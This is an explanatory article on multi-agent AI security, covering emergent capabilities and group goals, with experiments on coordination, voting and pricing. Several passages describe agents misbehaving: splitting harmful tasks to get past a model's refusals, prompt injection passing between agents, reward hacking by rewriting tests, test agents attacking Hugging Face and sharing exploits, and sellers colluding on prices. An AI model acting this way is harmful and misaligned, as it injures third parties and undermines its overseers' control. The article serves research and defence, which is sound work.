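# Multi-agent security: capabilities and goals that emerge among AI agents, and how their interactions could be secured

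## What is a multi-agent system, and what does it mean for a capability or a goal to emerge?

A multi-agent system consists of two or more AI agents that affect one another, either by exchanging messages or by changing their shared environment. Multi-agent security is the young field that studies the threats arising from these interactions and the defences against them. It is difficult in large part because a group of agents can have abilities and pursue aims that someone inspecting each agent separately would miss.

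### Agents, principals and the systems they form

An agent is an AI system that chooses actions and carries them out. Today it is usually a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text) connected to memory and to tools such as a web browser. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes AI agents as able to make plans to achieve goals, work through multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on their environment with little or no human oversight. Its examples of such actions are creating files, doing things on the web, and delegating tasks to other agents.

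The difference between an ordinary AI system and an agent is a matter of degree. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), the report that gave the subject most of its vocabulary, uses "agent" for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems and notes that the boundary is not always clear. A "principal", in the report's terms, is the person, group or organisation an agent acts for.

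*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) adds that the agents in a multi-agent system decide independently, may hold private information, and can adapt to what the others do. They can interact without addressing one another. If one agent posts product reviews and another reads them to advise a shopper, the two interact through the website, even if neither agent's principal knows that the other exists. The parts of older distributed software exchange messages in fixed formats, while agents often write to each other in ordinary language. This lets agents handle requests nobody planned for, but it also means that nobody can list in advance everything a message might lead its recipient to do.

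Agents can be related to one another in different ways. If someone asks an assistant to plan a family holiday, the assistant may act as an orchestrator, an agent that hands out tasks. It may send one subagent to compare flights and another to look for hotels, then assemble the results. All of these agents work for the same principal. Hammond and colleagues list several reasons a principal might want more than one agent: parts of the job may have to happen separately and at the same time, the whole job may be too complex for one agent, or a spare agent may succeed where another fails. A central planner keeps the work consistent, as Schroeder de Witt observes, but it is also a bottleneck, and if it fails, the whole system fails.

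A team of peers has no such centre. For example, self-driving cars on a motorway can form a platoon, a convoy that vehicles join and leave as they go and that improves the flow of traffic. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), which uses this example, says that complete decentralisation makes it harder to coordinate the group and to predict what it will do.

Peer agents with the same goal can still fail to achieve it. Hammond and colleagues showed this with two language models that chose driving actions in simulated scenes. They trained one on the American convention of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle and the other on the Indian convention of pulling to the left. Either convention works if everybody follows it, but this pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the training. The models, versions of GPT-3.5, are long out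 of date. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as agents get better at communicating, except where there is no time to communicate.

Agents can also meet as strangers, each acting for a different principal. For example, one person's agent offers a used bicycle on a marketplace and another person's agent bids for it. Both principals want a sale, but they disagree about the price, and neither chose the other's agent or can see its instructions. Schroeder de Witt's examples include trading agents that negotiate on market platforms and personal assistants that arrange appointments between their users. This arrangement is the hardest to secure by design because no single principal has authority over the whole system.

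Even inside one organisation, the connections between agents matter as much as the agents themselves. *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (2026) describes a team of agents that responds to security incidents. The agents pass messages and work from a shared record of evidence, recommended actions and approvals. Anyone who corrupted that record could mislead every agent without changing any of the models.

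### Emergence, and what resembles it

Hammond and colleagues define emergent behaviours as those that a complex entity exhibits but none of its interacting parts exhibits when viewed individually. For example, ants form bridges, and groups of people develop norms that no single person drew up.

Emergent behavior can come from simple rules. If four cars reach a crossing at the same moment and each is programmed to give way to the car on its right, each car behaves safely but none of them ever moves. Engineers call this a deadlock. According to *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, large systems of autonomous agents will not be free of deadlocks even if each agent is shown to be safe on its own. Safety is in this sense non-compositional, meaning that a group can lack it even when every member has it.

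Accumulation is different from emergence. A thousand agents that each translate one page produce a thousand translated pages, but a single agent could do the same with more time. Accumulation can still be dangerous. In a distributed denial-of-service attack, a large number of machines flood a website with traffic until it stops responding, although each machine's share is trivial. Hammond and colleagues discuss such attacks under security rather than emergence.

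The line between accumulation and emergence is not always clear. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones and colleagues as a case of mere accumulation. In it, an adversary split harmful tasks between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker model with fewer restrictions, and the combination succeeded far more often than either model alone. Yet *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) cites the same experiment to illustrate how a group might combine harmless individual capabilities into a harmful one. If emergence must come from the agents' own interaction, the experiment doesn't qualify, because a human divided the work and reassembled the pieces. It does qualify if the group only has to do something no member can do alone. This looser test is more useful for security, because the victim suffers the same harm either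 way.

The word "emergent" also has an older use in machine learning, which causes confusion. Hammond and colleagues quote a 2022 definition by Wei and colleagues that calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Size here means the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside one model. In a multi-agent system, the number of agents or the pattern of connections between them can change while every model stays the same. In a case between these two, a single agent may learn a new skill, such as using tools, because it trained in competition with others. Hammond and colleagues attribute that to selection pressure, since the skill belongs to the individual agent, which keeps it after leaving the group.

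### The termite mound

Hammond and colleagues worry about two kinds of emergence, emergent capabilities and emergent goals, and illustrate both with a termite mound. Building the mound is an emergent capability because the colony does it proficiently, even though a single termite may be incapable of it. It is also an emergent goal because, while it would be unreasonable to say that a single termite has the goal of building a mound, saying so of the colony predicts much of what the colony does. For example, someone who assumes that the colony is trying to have an intact mound will correctly expect it to close a hole in the wall.

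A group of agents can have an emergent capability without an emergent goal, and vice versa. The agents might between them have all the knowledge and access needed for a harmful project but show no tendency to start it. Another group might steadily pursue an outcome that it is bad at achieving. A tester who sets a group a task and watches whether it succeeds therefore learns about its capabilities but rather little about what it would do unasked. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "emergent collective agency" for populations of agents that show either capabilities or goals that no single agent possesses.

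A colony can be said to have a goal when ascribing one to it helps to predict what it does. Hammond and colleagues take this standard from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. People already talk about the intentions of countries and companies in this way, without supposing that they have minds. Jørgensen and colleagues apply the standard to groups, and count a group as a collective agent when its behaviour can be successfully predicted by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. A well-synchronised team meets that condition, unlike a random assortment of people going about their own business. The group does not need a leader, as an improvising jazz ensemble shows, and its members do not need to share an objective. Buyers and sellers want different things, but a market can still behave as a unit.

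This standard could count too many things as agents. In the formal framework of Jørgensen and colleagues, it provably does. They define an agent as something that responds rationally to a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. If the function gives every outcome the same number, any behavior is optimal, so anything qualifies as an agent. Describing something this way is never wrong, but it doesn't help predict what the thing will do. They therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose way of acting differs between at least two sets of circumstances. A stone doesn't meet this condition, but the termite colony does, because it behaves differently when its wall has a hole.

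Many philosophers of collective action have required more than prediction, for example that the group's members have some model of one another's minds. The behavioural standard drops that requirement. This helps with AI agents, whose internal workings are hard to read, but it limits what a finding of collective agency can mean. Under this standard, saying that a group of agents has a goal is only a claim about what the group will do next. It leaves open whether any member represents that goal and who is responsible for it.

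### Safety, security and two recurring faults

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as protection from unintentional harm and security as protection from deliberate harm. Hammond and colleagues prefer to define safety as preventing harm from an entity and security as preventing harm to it. The two distinctions usually agree. An agent that deletes the wrong folder by mistake is a safety problem under both, and a thief who tricks an agent into revealing its principal's bank details is a security problem under both.

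Safety and security are harder to separate when agents act in groups. If agents break into another company's computers and no human told them to, the same event is a safety failure for their developer and a security breach for the other company. Schroeder de Witt therefore counts unintentionally misbehaving agents among the possible attackers, along with states, criminals and corporate competitors. The field mainly takes from security the habit of planning for the worst case. For example, when attackers take over several machines in a network, defenders usually assume that all of the machines are working together for one powerful adversary, and Schroeder de Witt suggests a similar assumption for agents.

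Individual agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone plants text in what an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent treats it as an instruction. In a multi-agent system, an agent that reads such text may pass it on to other agents in its messages.

Reward hacking is scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. A typical case is a coding agent that rewrites the tests its program has to pass and leaves the program broken.

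### How the field formed

Parts of multi-agent security are much older than the name. In 1982 Leslie Lamport and colleagues published foundational work on how computers can reach agreement when some of them are faulty or send false messages. By 2008 Los Angeles International Airport was using a system that modelled security as a game between guards and attackers, in which the guards commit to a randomised strategy. This research stayed in separate disciplines, and little of it dealt with agents that reason in ordinary language.

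The name "multi-agent security" dates from a workshop on 16 December 2023 in New Orleans, at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. In the call for papers for the *Multi-Agent Security Workshop*, Mehta (2023) described it as the first of its kind and complained that researchers in cybersecurity, AI capabilities, safety and policy had few places to share what they knew. The NeurIPS programme, *Multi-Agent Security*, gives the workshop's full title as "Multi-Agent Security: Security as Key to AI Safety" and lists Schroeder de Witt and Mehta among six organisers. Hammond's (2023) keynote at the workshop, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, outlined a forthcoming report of the same title.

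The report, published in February 2025, has 44 authors from the Cooperative AI Foundation, where Hammond is research director, and from universities and AI companies. It sorts failures by the agents' goals and what their designers intended. Miscoordination is failure to cooperate despite a shared goal, as with the two driving models. Conflict is failure to cooperate when goals differ. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, as when pricing programs that should compete keep prices high together. The report lists seven risk factors that can lead to these failures, including emergent agency and multi-agent security, which it covers in neighbouring chapters.

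Schroeder de Witt's *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* followed later in 2025, with a longer version in 2026. It argues for a separate discipline because each existing one covers only part of the problem: AI security concentrates on attacks against single models, cybersecurity on fixed protocols and access controls, and game theory on players near equilibrium (a state in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone). The proposed discipline would study threats, defences and the trade-off between them, since every restriction on how agents interact reduces the benefit of having them interact. The 2026 version calls its approach anticipatory, meaning that it covers threats that interaction makes possible even if attackers have not yet widely used them. Experiments have followed, including *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* by Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), presented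 at another leading machine learning conference. It ran three misuse tests designed for single agents on multi-agent systems, varying the agents' roles, connections and memory across six models.

In early 2025, emergent agency was the most speculative of the multi-agent risks that Hammond and colleagues described. They gave at least one case study for every other failure mode and risk factor, but none for this one. They knew of simple robots, modelled on termites, that built large structures without central coordination, but of no collective agency among advanced agents such as those built on language models. Nor did they know of any collective agency that posed an obvious risk. In *New Report*, the announcement that accompanied publication, the Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledged that most of the dynamics it described had "not yet emerged".

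Eighteen months later, Anderson (2026) judged in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the same foundation, that threats described in the report and in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* had come true. In the most prominent case, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents together reached milestones they could not have reached alone.

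## How can a group of agents do what none of its members can do alone?

Suppose that 45 agents search a large program for one flaw, and that each has a 2% chance of finding it. The chance that all of them miss it is 0.98^45, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 60%. This increase comes from the number of attempts rather than from any new ability, so a single agent that made 45 attempts would do just as well, only more slowly.

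Suppose a task has three steps and each of three agents can do only one step, a different one for each agent, with a 90% chance of success. Together they finish the task 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 of the time, or about 73%. No agent can finish it alone, however often it tries. This is emergence, at least in the looser sense that the group does something no member can do.

Real groups often fall somewhere between these two cases, and where they fall depends on how the agents help one another.

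Both calculations assume the agents fail independently. If the 45 searchers were copies of one model with the same blind spot, they would tend to miss the same flaw, and in the extreme case their joint chance of finding it would still be 2%.

### Combining skills and access

A group of agents can do what none of its members can do alone when the members differ, for instance in skill. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, one narrow system plans research, another predicts the properties of molecules, and a third synthesises chemicals. If someone connects them in a loop, so that each test informs the next design, they could produce dangerous compounds far beyond the scope of any one of them.

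Agents may also differ in access. If one agent can read a company's customer records but cannot send email, and another can send email but cannot read the records, together they can leak the records. An administrator who reviewed each agent's permissions separately might well approve both.

This mechanism underlies the hypothesis that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents. People already use it to split harmful work into parts that each look harmless. A group that Underhill (2025) identifies as GTG-1002 in *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* did this in a 2025 espionage campaign. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, do 80–90% of the work against roughly thirty organisations and succeeded against a few. Humans chose the targets and divided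 the work, so the case shows that splitting works but is little evidence of whether agents would come up with it themselves.

Parts much simpler than agents can also combine into a system with new abilities. A classic example is the actor-critic program in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards. The actor chooses moves, and the critic predicts how much reward will follow. In a maze with a reward at the exit, the critic first learns that the square next to the exit is valuable, because the reward comes immediately afterwards. It then learns that the square before that one is valuable, because it leads to a valuable square, and so on back to the entrance. The actor looks only one square ahead and moves to whichever square the critic rates highest, while the critic never moves. Hammond and colleagues describe this as a myopic actor and a passive critic combining into a system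 capable of long-term planning.

Jørgensen and colleagues analysed a single-move version of the actor-critic system. In their model, the actor's utility is the reward that the critic predicts, and the critic's utility depends only on how accurate its predictions are. Neither maximises the real reward, but the researchers prove that the pair can be faithfully described as one agent that does. An older method for finding incentives, when applied to the actor and the critic separately, suggests that neither has any reason to manipulate the state of the world. This misses the incentive that the pair has to manipulate the state, which determines the reward.

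### Sharing discoveries and specialising

Agents that start out identical can diverge as they learn different things. If one finds that an approach fails, it can tell the others so they don't have to try it. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that this will be a main reason for agents to communicate, since it is difficult to know in advance which approach will work on a hard problem. Agents can also share harmful discoveries, as OpenAI's test agents did with exploits in July 2026.

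It is hard to show that sharing work among agents helps. Epoch AI, a research group, cites Anthropic's research assistant, in which a lead agent coordinates several subagents. The assistant beat a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test, but it also used 3.75 times as many tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. A single agent might have closed some of the gap if it had used as many tokens.

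Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a more informative experiment. The researchers asked 45 agents to find vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit, in 15 open-source software projects. Every agent had the same instructions, its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each finding was valid and new. For comparison, the researchers ran independent agents, each assigned to a different section of the code. The results below are from runs with Claude Mythos Preview as the model.

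| | Coordinating group | Independent agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerabilities found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Where they searched | anywhere in the projects | assigned sections of core code |
| Found by both | 12 | 12 |

The group found almost thirteen times as many flaws as the independent agents (266 to 21), but it used about four times as many tokens, so its advantage per token was about three to one. It also had more code to search. Roughly half of its findings were outside the core directories to which the researchers had confined the independent agents. In core code alone, the group found about five flaws per million tokens and the independent agents about three, a difference small enough that Anthropic calls the two methods comparable.

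Anthropic also calls them largely complementary, because they had only 12 findings in common, but the group contributed far more of the findings that weren't shared. The independent agents missed 254 of the group's 266 findings, while the group missed 9 of the independent agents' 21.

It is unclear how much of this was due to coordination, because the group had a forum, peer review, a longer run and a free choice of where to look, and the independent agents had none of these. Anthropic does not report results for independent agents with the same freedom and the same 27 million tokens, which would be the natural comparison. The model also mattered, since a group running on Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 vulnerabilities.

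Some signs suggest that the group did more than add up its members' separate work. The agents built their own tools and learned to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, although nobody had assigned them roles. The group also kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate. This could be because the agents used the forum to avoid repeating one another's work, or because the 15 projects contained far more flaws than the group had time to find.

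### Checking one another's work

Long tasks are hard for language models because small error rates compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will probably fail within the first hundred steps. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, dealt with this by giving each agent a single step and having several agents vote on each step.

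Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 2^20 − 1 moves, a little over a million. In earlier tests, single models had gone wrong after at most a few hundred. In the voting system, fresh agents propose the next move until one proposal is k votes ahead of every other. If each agent is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to a single rival (the worst case), the right move wins with probability

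1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

For p = 0.99 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a million moves, which would still spoil most attempts at the whole puzzle. Each additional vote of margin cuts the error rate by a factor of about 99, so with k = 4 the vote goes wrong about once in a hundred million moves, and an attempt succeeds about 99% of the time. The real system completed the puzzle without a mistake, using relatively small models.

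Meyerson and colleagues call this a "multi-agent advantage", by analogy with quantum advantage. A short conventional program can also solve the puzzle, but the point was to test reliability. The result is impressive but has two major limitations. Humans had already decided what counted as a step, which is much of the difficulty in most real projects, and voting removes only the errors that the agents don't share.

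Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, quantify that second condition. Suppose that each agent is wrong 5.5% of the time and that the errors of different agents have a fairly low correlation of 0.12. In their simplest model of shared failure, no number of votes can bring the error rate below about 0.7%. That rate might be acceptable for a task of ten steps, but it is far too high for a task of a million. Meyerson and colleagues tried to reduce shared errors by discarding badly formatted answers, on the theory that an agent that gets the format wrong has probably got the reasoning wrong too.

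Checking also helps on more realistic tasks. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group on six benchmarks, including financial analysis, web browsing and software engineering. Groups in which an orchestrator or other agents checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, while groups that only pasted their members' answers together made 4.6% more.

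The same study reports that unchecked groups amplify errors 17.2 times and groups with an orchestrator 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures cause, not the increase in failed tasks. Groups failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

### Keeping memory outside any one agent

A language model works from its context, the text it is processing, which in a long task includes everything it has done so far. Models tend to make more mistakes as the context grows. A group of agents can avoid this by keeping its memory outside their contexts, such as in a shared file or in notes that one agent writes for the next.

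Anchan and Sen measured the effect with a bookkeeping task in which the model had to keep a running balance through a series of transactions. Some transactions referred to earlier ones only by number, so an entry might cancel a withdrawal from eight steps before without repeating the amount. In one arrangement, a single agent worked through the whole ledger in one long conversation. In the other, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a short note with the balance, the amounts on hold and the last twelve transactions, and the next agent started from that note alone. Both arrangements used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, on the same 100 ledgers at each length.

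| Transactions | Final balance correct, one agent | Final balance correct, agents with notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The single agent's error rate per step rose from under 3% at the start to about 70% in the longest contexts. The agents with notes never had a long context, so they never reached that stage. At 100 transactions the two arrangements wrote about the same number of tokens, so the advantage there didn't come from extra output. (On the shorter ledgers the agents with notes did write more.)

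Whatever an agent leaves out of its note is lost to its successors. Anchan and Sen call this loss the handoff tax, and they call the errors caused by a long context the attention tax. Dividing the work helps when it avoids more of the attention tax than it adds in handoff tax. They measured the two taxes separately and predicted that dividing the work would start to help at around 10 transactions. It helped at all three lengths they tried, as predicted, but all three were well above 10, so nobody has yet observed the point where it starts to help. In the Towers of Hanoi, the handoff tax is close to zero because the position of every disk fits in a short message.

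A single agent can also use this mechanism by writing a note, clearing its context and carrying on from the note, and some systems already work this way. In a group, several agents can read and extend the same notes at once. If one agent discovers something dangerous and writes it down, shutting that agent down does not remove the discovery from the group.

### When groups do worse

Communication loses information, and there is a theorem about when that loss is fatal to a group's advantage. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from the case in which one agent has the full context C and the members of a group see only messages M derived from it. If Y is the correct answer, the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives

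I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than the text it summarises. It follows that a single agent that makes perfect use of its context can do at least as well as any group working from the messages.

Tran and Kiela compared single agents with groups on questions that require combining several facts. They used four models and five group designs, and gave each system the same budget of thinking tokens. The single agent matched or beat the groups at every budget above 100 tokens. At 500 tokens, for example, it averaged 39.0%, and the best group design, a debate, averaged 38.0%. The groups did better at 100 tokens, but that is too few for useful reasoning in either arrangement. Tran and Kiela suspect that many reported advantages of groups come from uncounted computation.

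The theorem assumes that agents make perfect use of a long context. Real agents don't, which is why notes helped in the bookkeeping task. It also assumes that the messages come from information the single agent already has. If one member can open a database that the others can't, its messages contain something new and the inequality no longer applies. The theorem therefore covers only groups that divide up information a single agent already has.

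In practice, results vary greatly by task. Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement with matched computation. On financial analysis, groups with an orchestrator scored 63.1% on average, against 34.9% for single agents, a relative gain of 80.8%. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, every kind of group did worse than single agents, and the worst scored 17.0% against 56.8%, a relative loss of 70%. The average effect across all combinations was a loss of 0.3%, which obscures these large differences between tasks.

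The records of individual runs show why. A financial question splits naturally, so one agent can read regulatory news while another searches company filings and a third looks at operations. A single agent can make a wall in Minecraft in three quick actions. When a group of three did it, only one agent did necessary work. Another looked up the recipe, which is instantaneous, and the other checked the inventory, which all of them could already see.

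Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This fits their results in software engineering, where single agents averaged 52.2% and every kind of group did slightly worse. The rule correctly classified 15 of 16 pairings of model and benchmark. But the statistical effect behind it weakened when they accounted for all their data coming from just six benchmarks. Their strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also now more than a year old.

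How the work is divided matters as much as whether it is divided at all. In an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues, discussed by Anchan and Sen, models had to calculate investors' results from long tables of prices. When an expert divided the work, giving each investor a separate agent, GPT-5's score rose from 57.0 to 96.5. Automatically designed groups gained at most 6.6 points. Even with the expert's design, the older GPT-4o rose only from 22.1 to 22.6, presumably because it failed at the smaller tasks too.

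Larger groups also devote more of their effort to coordination. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, doubling the number of agents roughly tripled the number of turns. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that in web development, token use per agent was lowest at about eight agents and rose beyond that. Such limits matter when the computing budget is fixed, but an attacker with plenty of computing power may keep adding agents even when doing so is inefficient.

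Anthropic tried much larger groups on a task in which the agents depended on one another. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play on the web, using a forum and a shared code repository. The games were bad, with inscrutable interfaces and a pace unsuited to human players. The results were much the same whether the researchers let the agents form their own teams, chose the teams for them or appointed one agent as chief executive.

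The way the agents failed depended on the model. With 80 agents, groups running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the code, but few made it into the game because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the most recent of the five models, both shared files and got its changes accepted. The agents' similarity could also cause problems. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate branches of the code the same name.

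Even agents that only have to talk to one another can do badly. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own, and pooling these should have shown the group which option was right. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly 100% of the time. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, and groups running on other models between 17% and 36%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Psychologists have seen the same failure in human committees, which tend to discuss what everybody already knows.

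Whether 85% is a failure depends on the comparison. An agent with only its own share of the facts would presumably choose wrongly most of the time, so the Mythos 5 groups could do something that their members could not. It also isn't always possible to give one agent all the facts, for example when the facts belong to different companies. The weaker groups had everything they needed and still did worse than chance. Telling agents to listen more to a lone dissenter is not an easy fix because, as Anthropic points out, an agent that trusts unsupported claims more readily is also easier to lie to.

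## How can a group pursue a goal that nobody gave it?

In the experiments described so far, the group supplied the ability to reach a goal that people had chosen. Groups can also work towards things that nobody asked for. When Anthropic put AI sellers into a simulated market, each trying to maximise its own profit, they ended up keeping prices high together. Saying that this group had the goal of high prices might really explain its behaviour, or it might just be a figure of speech.

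### What it takes for a group to have a goal

The standard of ascribing a goal to something when doing so helps to predict its behaviour goes back to *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981), which compares this with other ways of making predictions. A cook can use simple physics to predict what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The owner of an alarm clock can ignore the physics and assume that the clock will do what its makers designed it to do. With a chess computer, it is easier to assume that the machine wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and so won't take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so. Dennett calls this last approach the intentional stance, which means working out what the thing ought to believe and want, given its situation, and then predicting that it will do whatever serves those wants.

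The same procedure works for groups, such as the termite colony. An observer who guesses that a group of sellers wants to keep the price of an umbrella at 16 can predict that if one seller drops to 15, the others will act to bring the price back up, even if no seller's instructions mention 16. Formal measures of goal-directedness are meant to quantify how useful such a guess is.

One objection is that this is only a manner of speaking. Dennett himself applies the intentional stance to thermostats and clams, and cites an electrician who explained that lightning always "wants" to find the best way to the ground. If even lightning can want something, saying that a group of agents does isn't very informative. Dennett answers that whether something has beliefs and desires is an objective matter, but that the only way to confirm it is to test whether the intentional stance predicts its behaviour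 reliably and over a wide range. He has also compared beliefs to centres of gravity, and notes in *Real Patterns* that some philosophers attacked the comparison because centres of gravity are obviously fictions, and others because they are obviously real.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that if the best explanations of what a group does have to refer to its goals, we have a provisional reason to think those goals are real. Physicists have the same kind of reason to believe in electromagnetic fields. List developed this view with the philosopher Philip Pettit. Economists, for example, explain what firms do by treating them as agents that want profit, and scholars of international relations often treat states in a similar way.

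List also thinks that predictability is only evidence of agency. To be an agent, a group must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. An investigator could look for these in a group of AI agents. For example, a shared file could hold the group's description of the world and its to-do list, and agents that came and went could act on both.

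Many coordinated groups fail List's test. When workers go on strike, for example, each worker's own reasons explain what happens, so we don't need to attribute a goal to the strikers as a group. Dennett's test can give a different answer, because someone might predict the strike quite well by treating the strikers as one agent.

### Voting on reasons

The argument that a group can have attitudes of its own rests largely on a puzzle about voting. Suppose three agents look after a company's data and must decide whether to delete an old database. They agree to delete it only if nothing uses it any more, a backup exists and the law allows it. Each agent thinks that one condition fails, and each picks a different one.

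| | Unused? | Backed up? | Legal? | Delete? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Agent C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The agents unanimously refuse to delete the database if they vote on the deletion itself, but if they vote on each condition separately and delete it when all the conditions pass, every condition passes by two votes to one and they delete it. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) calls this the discursive dilemma. His example is three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund safety equipment. The dilemma generalises a paradox that legal scholars had found in courts with several judges.

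If each agent accepts each condition with probability 2/3, independently of everything else, the two procedures disagree about 20% of the time. A single condition passes 74% of the time and all three pass about 41% of the time, but a majority of the agents favours deletion only about 21% of the time. In the other 20% of cases, a group that votes on conditions would act although most of its members would refuse. The extreme case in the table, where all three would refuse, happens about 2% of the time, which is the highest rate that any acceptance probability can produce with independent votes.

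Voting on the action itself would avoid this, but the group would then have declared that the database is unused, backed up and legal to delete while refusing to delete it. Pettit points out that groups often reach such judgments at different times. The agents might record in March that the database is unused, in April that it is backed up and in May that deleting it is legal. An agent that consults the record in June will find every condition met and delete the database. Agents that share a memory are rather likely to work this way, because the purpose of the memory is to save them from reopening old questions.

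List and Pettit proved a theorem about this problem. In Pettit's summary, a group can't be sure of both following its members' views on every issue and being consistent. Requiring unanimity on every condition would have saved the database, but groups that require unanimity often can't decide anything. Pettit argues that many groups choose consistency, and that these groups deserve to count as subjects in their own right because they may reach conclusions that most or even all of their members reject.

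The puzzle shows that asking each agent whether it would take an action doesn't settle whether the group will. It doesn't show that such mismatches are common, since they require members to disagree in a particular pattern, and copies of one model that see the same evidence will mostly agree. The pattern is more plausible if the agents have different information. A single deletion also doesn't show that the group has a goal. For that, the group's procedure would need to repeatedly favor the same outcome.

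### Sellers that keep prices high

Incentives can supply that steady push. Anthropic's market was a Bertrand game, a standard economic model in which sellers offer the same product and customers buy from whoever is cheapest. Three to eight agents took part, all paying the same wholesale price.

If the game lasted only one round, we would expect the sellers to compete away nearly all of their profit. Suppose three sellers buy at 10, sell at 16, and share the customers equally. Each seller earns an average of 2 per customer in the market. A seller that drops its price to 15.99 gets all the customers and earns 5.99 per customer instead. The others have the same incentive, so the price falls until it is barely above 10.

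Repetition changes this. If the others respond to a price cut by selling at cost from then on, the seller that cut its price gives up a profit of 2 in every round for about 6 in one round. The cut is worthwhile only if the game will probably end within about three rounds. With n sellers, undercutting gains about n rounds of shared profit, so high prices are easier to sustain in small groups and long games. Sustaining them also requires that the sellers not know which round is the last, since they would otherwise have a reason to undercut in it.

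When the agents had a private channel, they colluded. In the first round, one told the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on price floors. When Anthropic then removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny, using the public board where they listed them.

The version with a private channel is clear evidence of collusion. It is also a simple kind of emergence, because each agent had knowingly adopted the aim by round 3, although nobody had assigned it. The version without a channel is closer to a group goal that no member has stated, but the evidence is weaker. Identical sellers also charge identical prices under perfect competition. The difference is how far the price is above cost, and Anthropic's account doesn't include that figure or the number of games played.

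The sellers resemble strikers under List's test, since each one's interest in its own profit is enough to explain the high prices. An investigator could therefore in principle predict the outcome from the agents' instructions and the rules of the market, but would find only an ordinary request to make money in the instructions alone.

Incentives of this kind don't always lead agents to cooperate. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. The agents could talk to one another, as the colluding sellers could, but because they were so similar, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their total score.

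### Conventions nobody chose

Unlike the agents in the market, those in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) had no conflict of interest to overcome. They played a naming game in which a program repeatedly picked two agents at random from a group of 24, and each of the two chose one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent could see its last five turns. The prompt didn't mention a group, so agents had no reason to try to bring about general agreement.

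Every group nevertheless settled on a single letter. This took no more than 15 rounds with three of the four models, and longer with the oldest, Llama 2. Groups of 200 agreed about as quickly. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the mechanism doesn't require much ability. An agent almost always repeats a choice that has just succeeded and switches after one that has just failed, so any letter that gets ahead tends to gain further.

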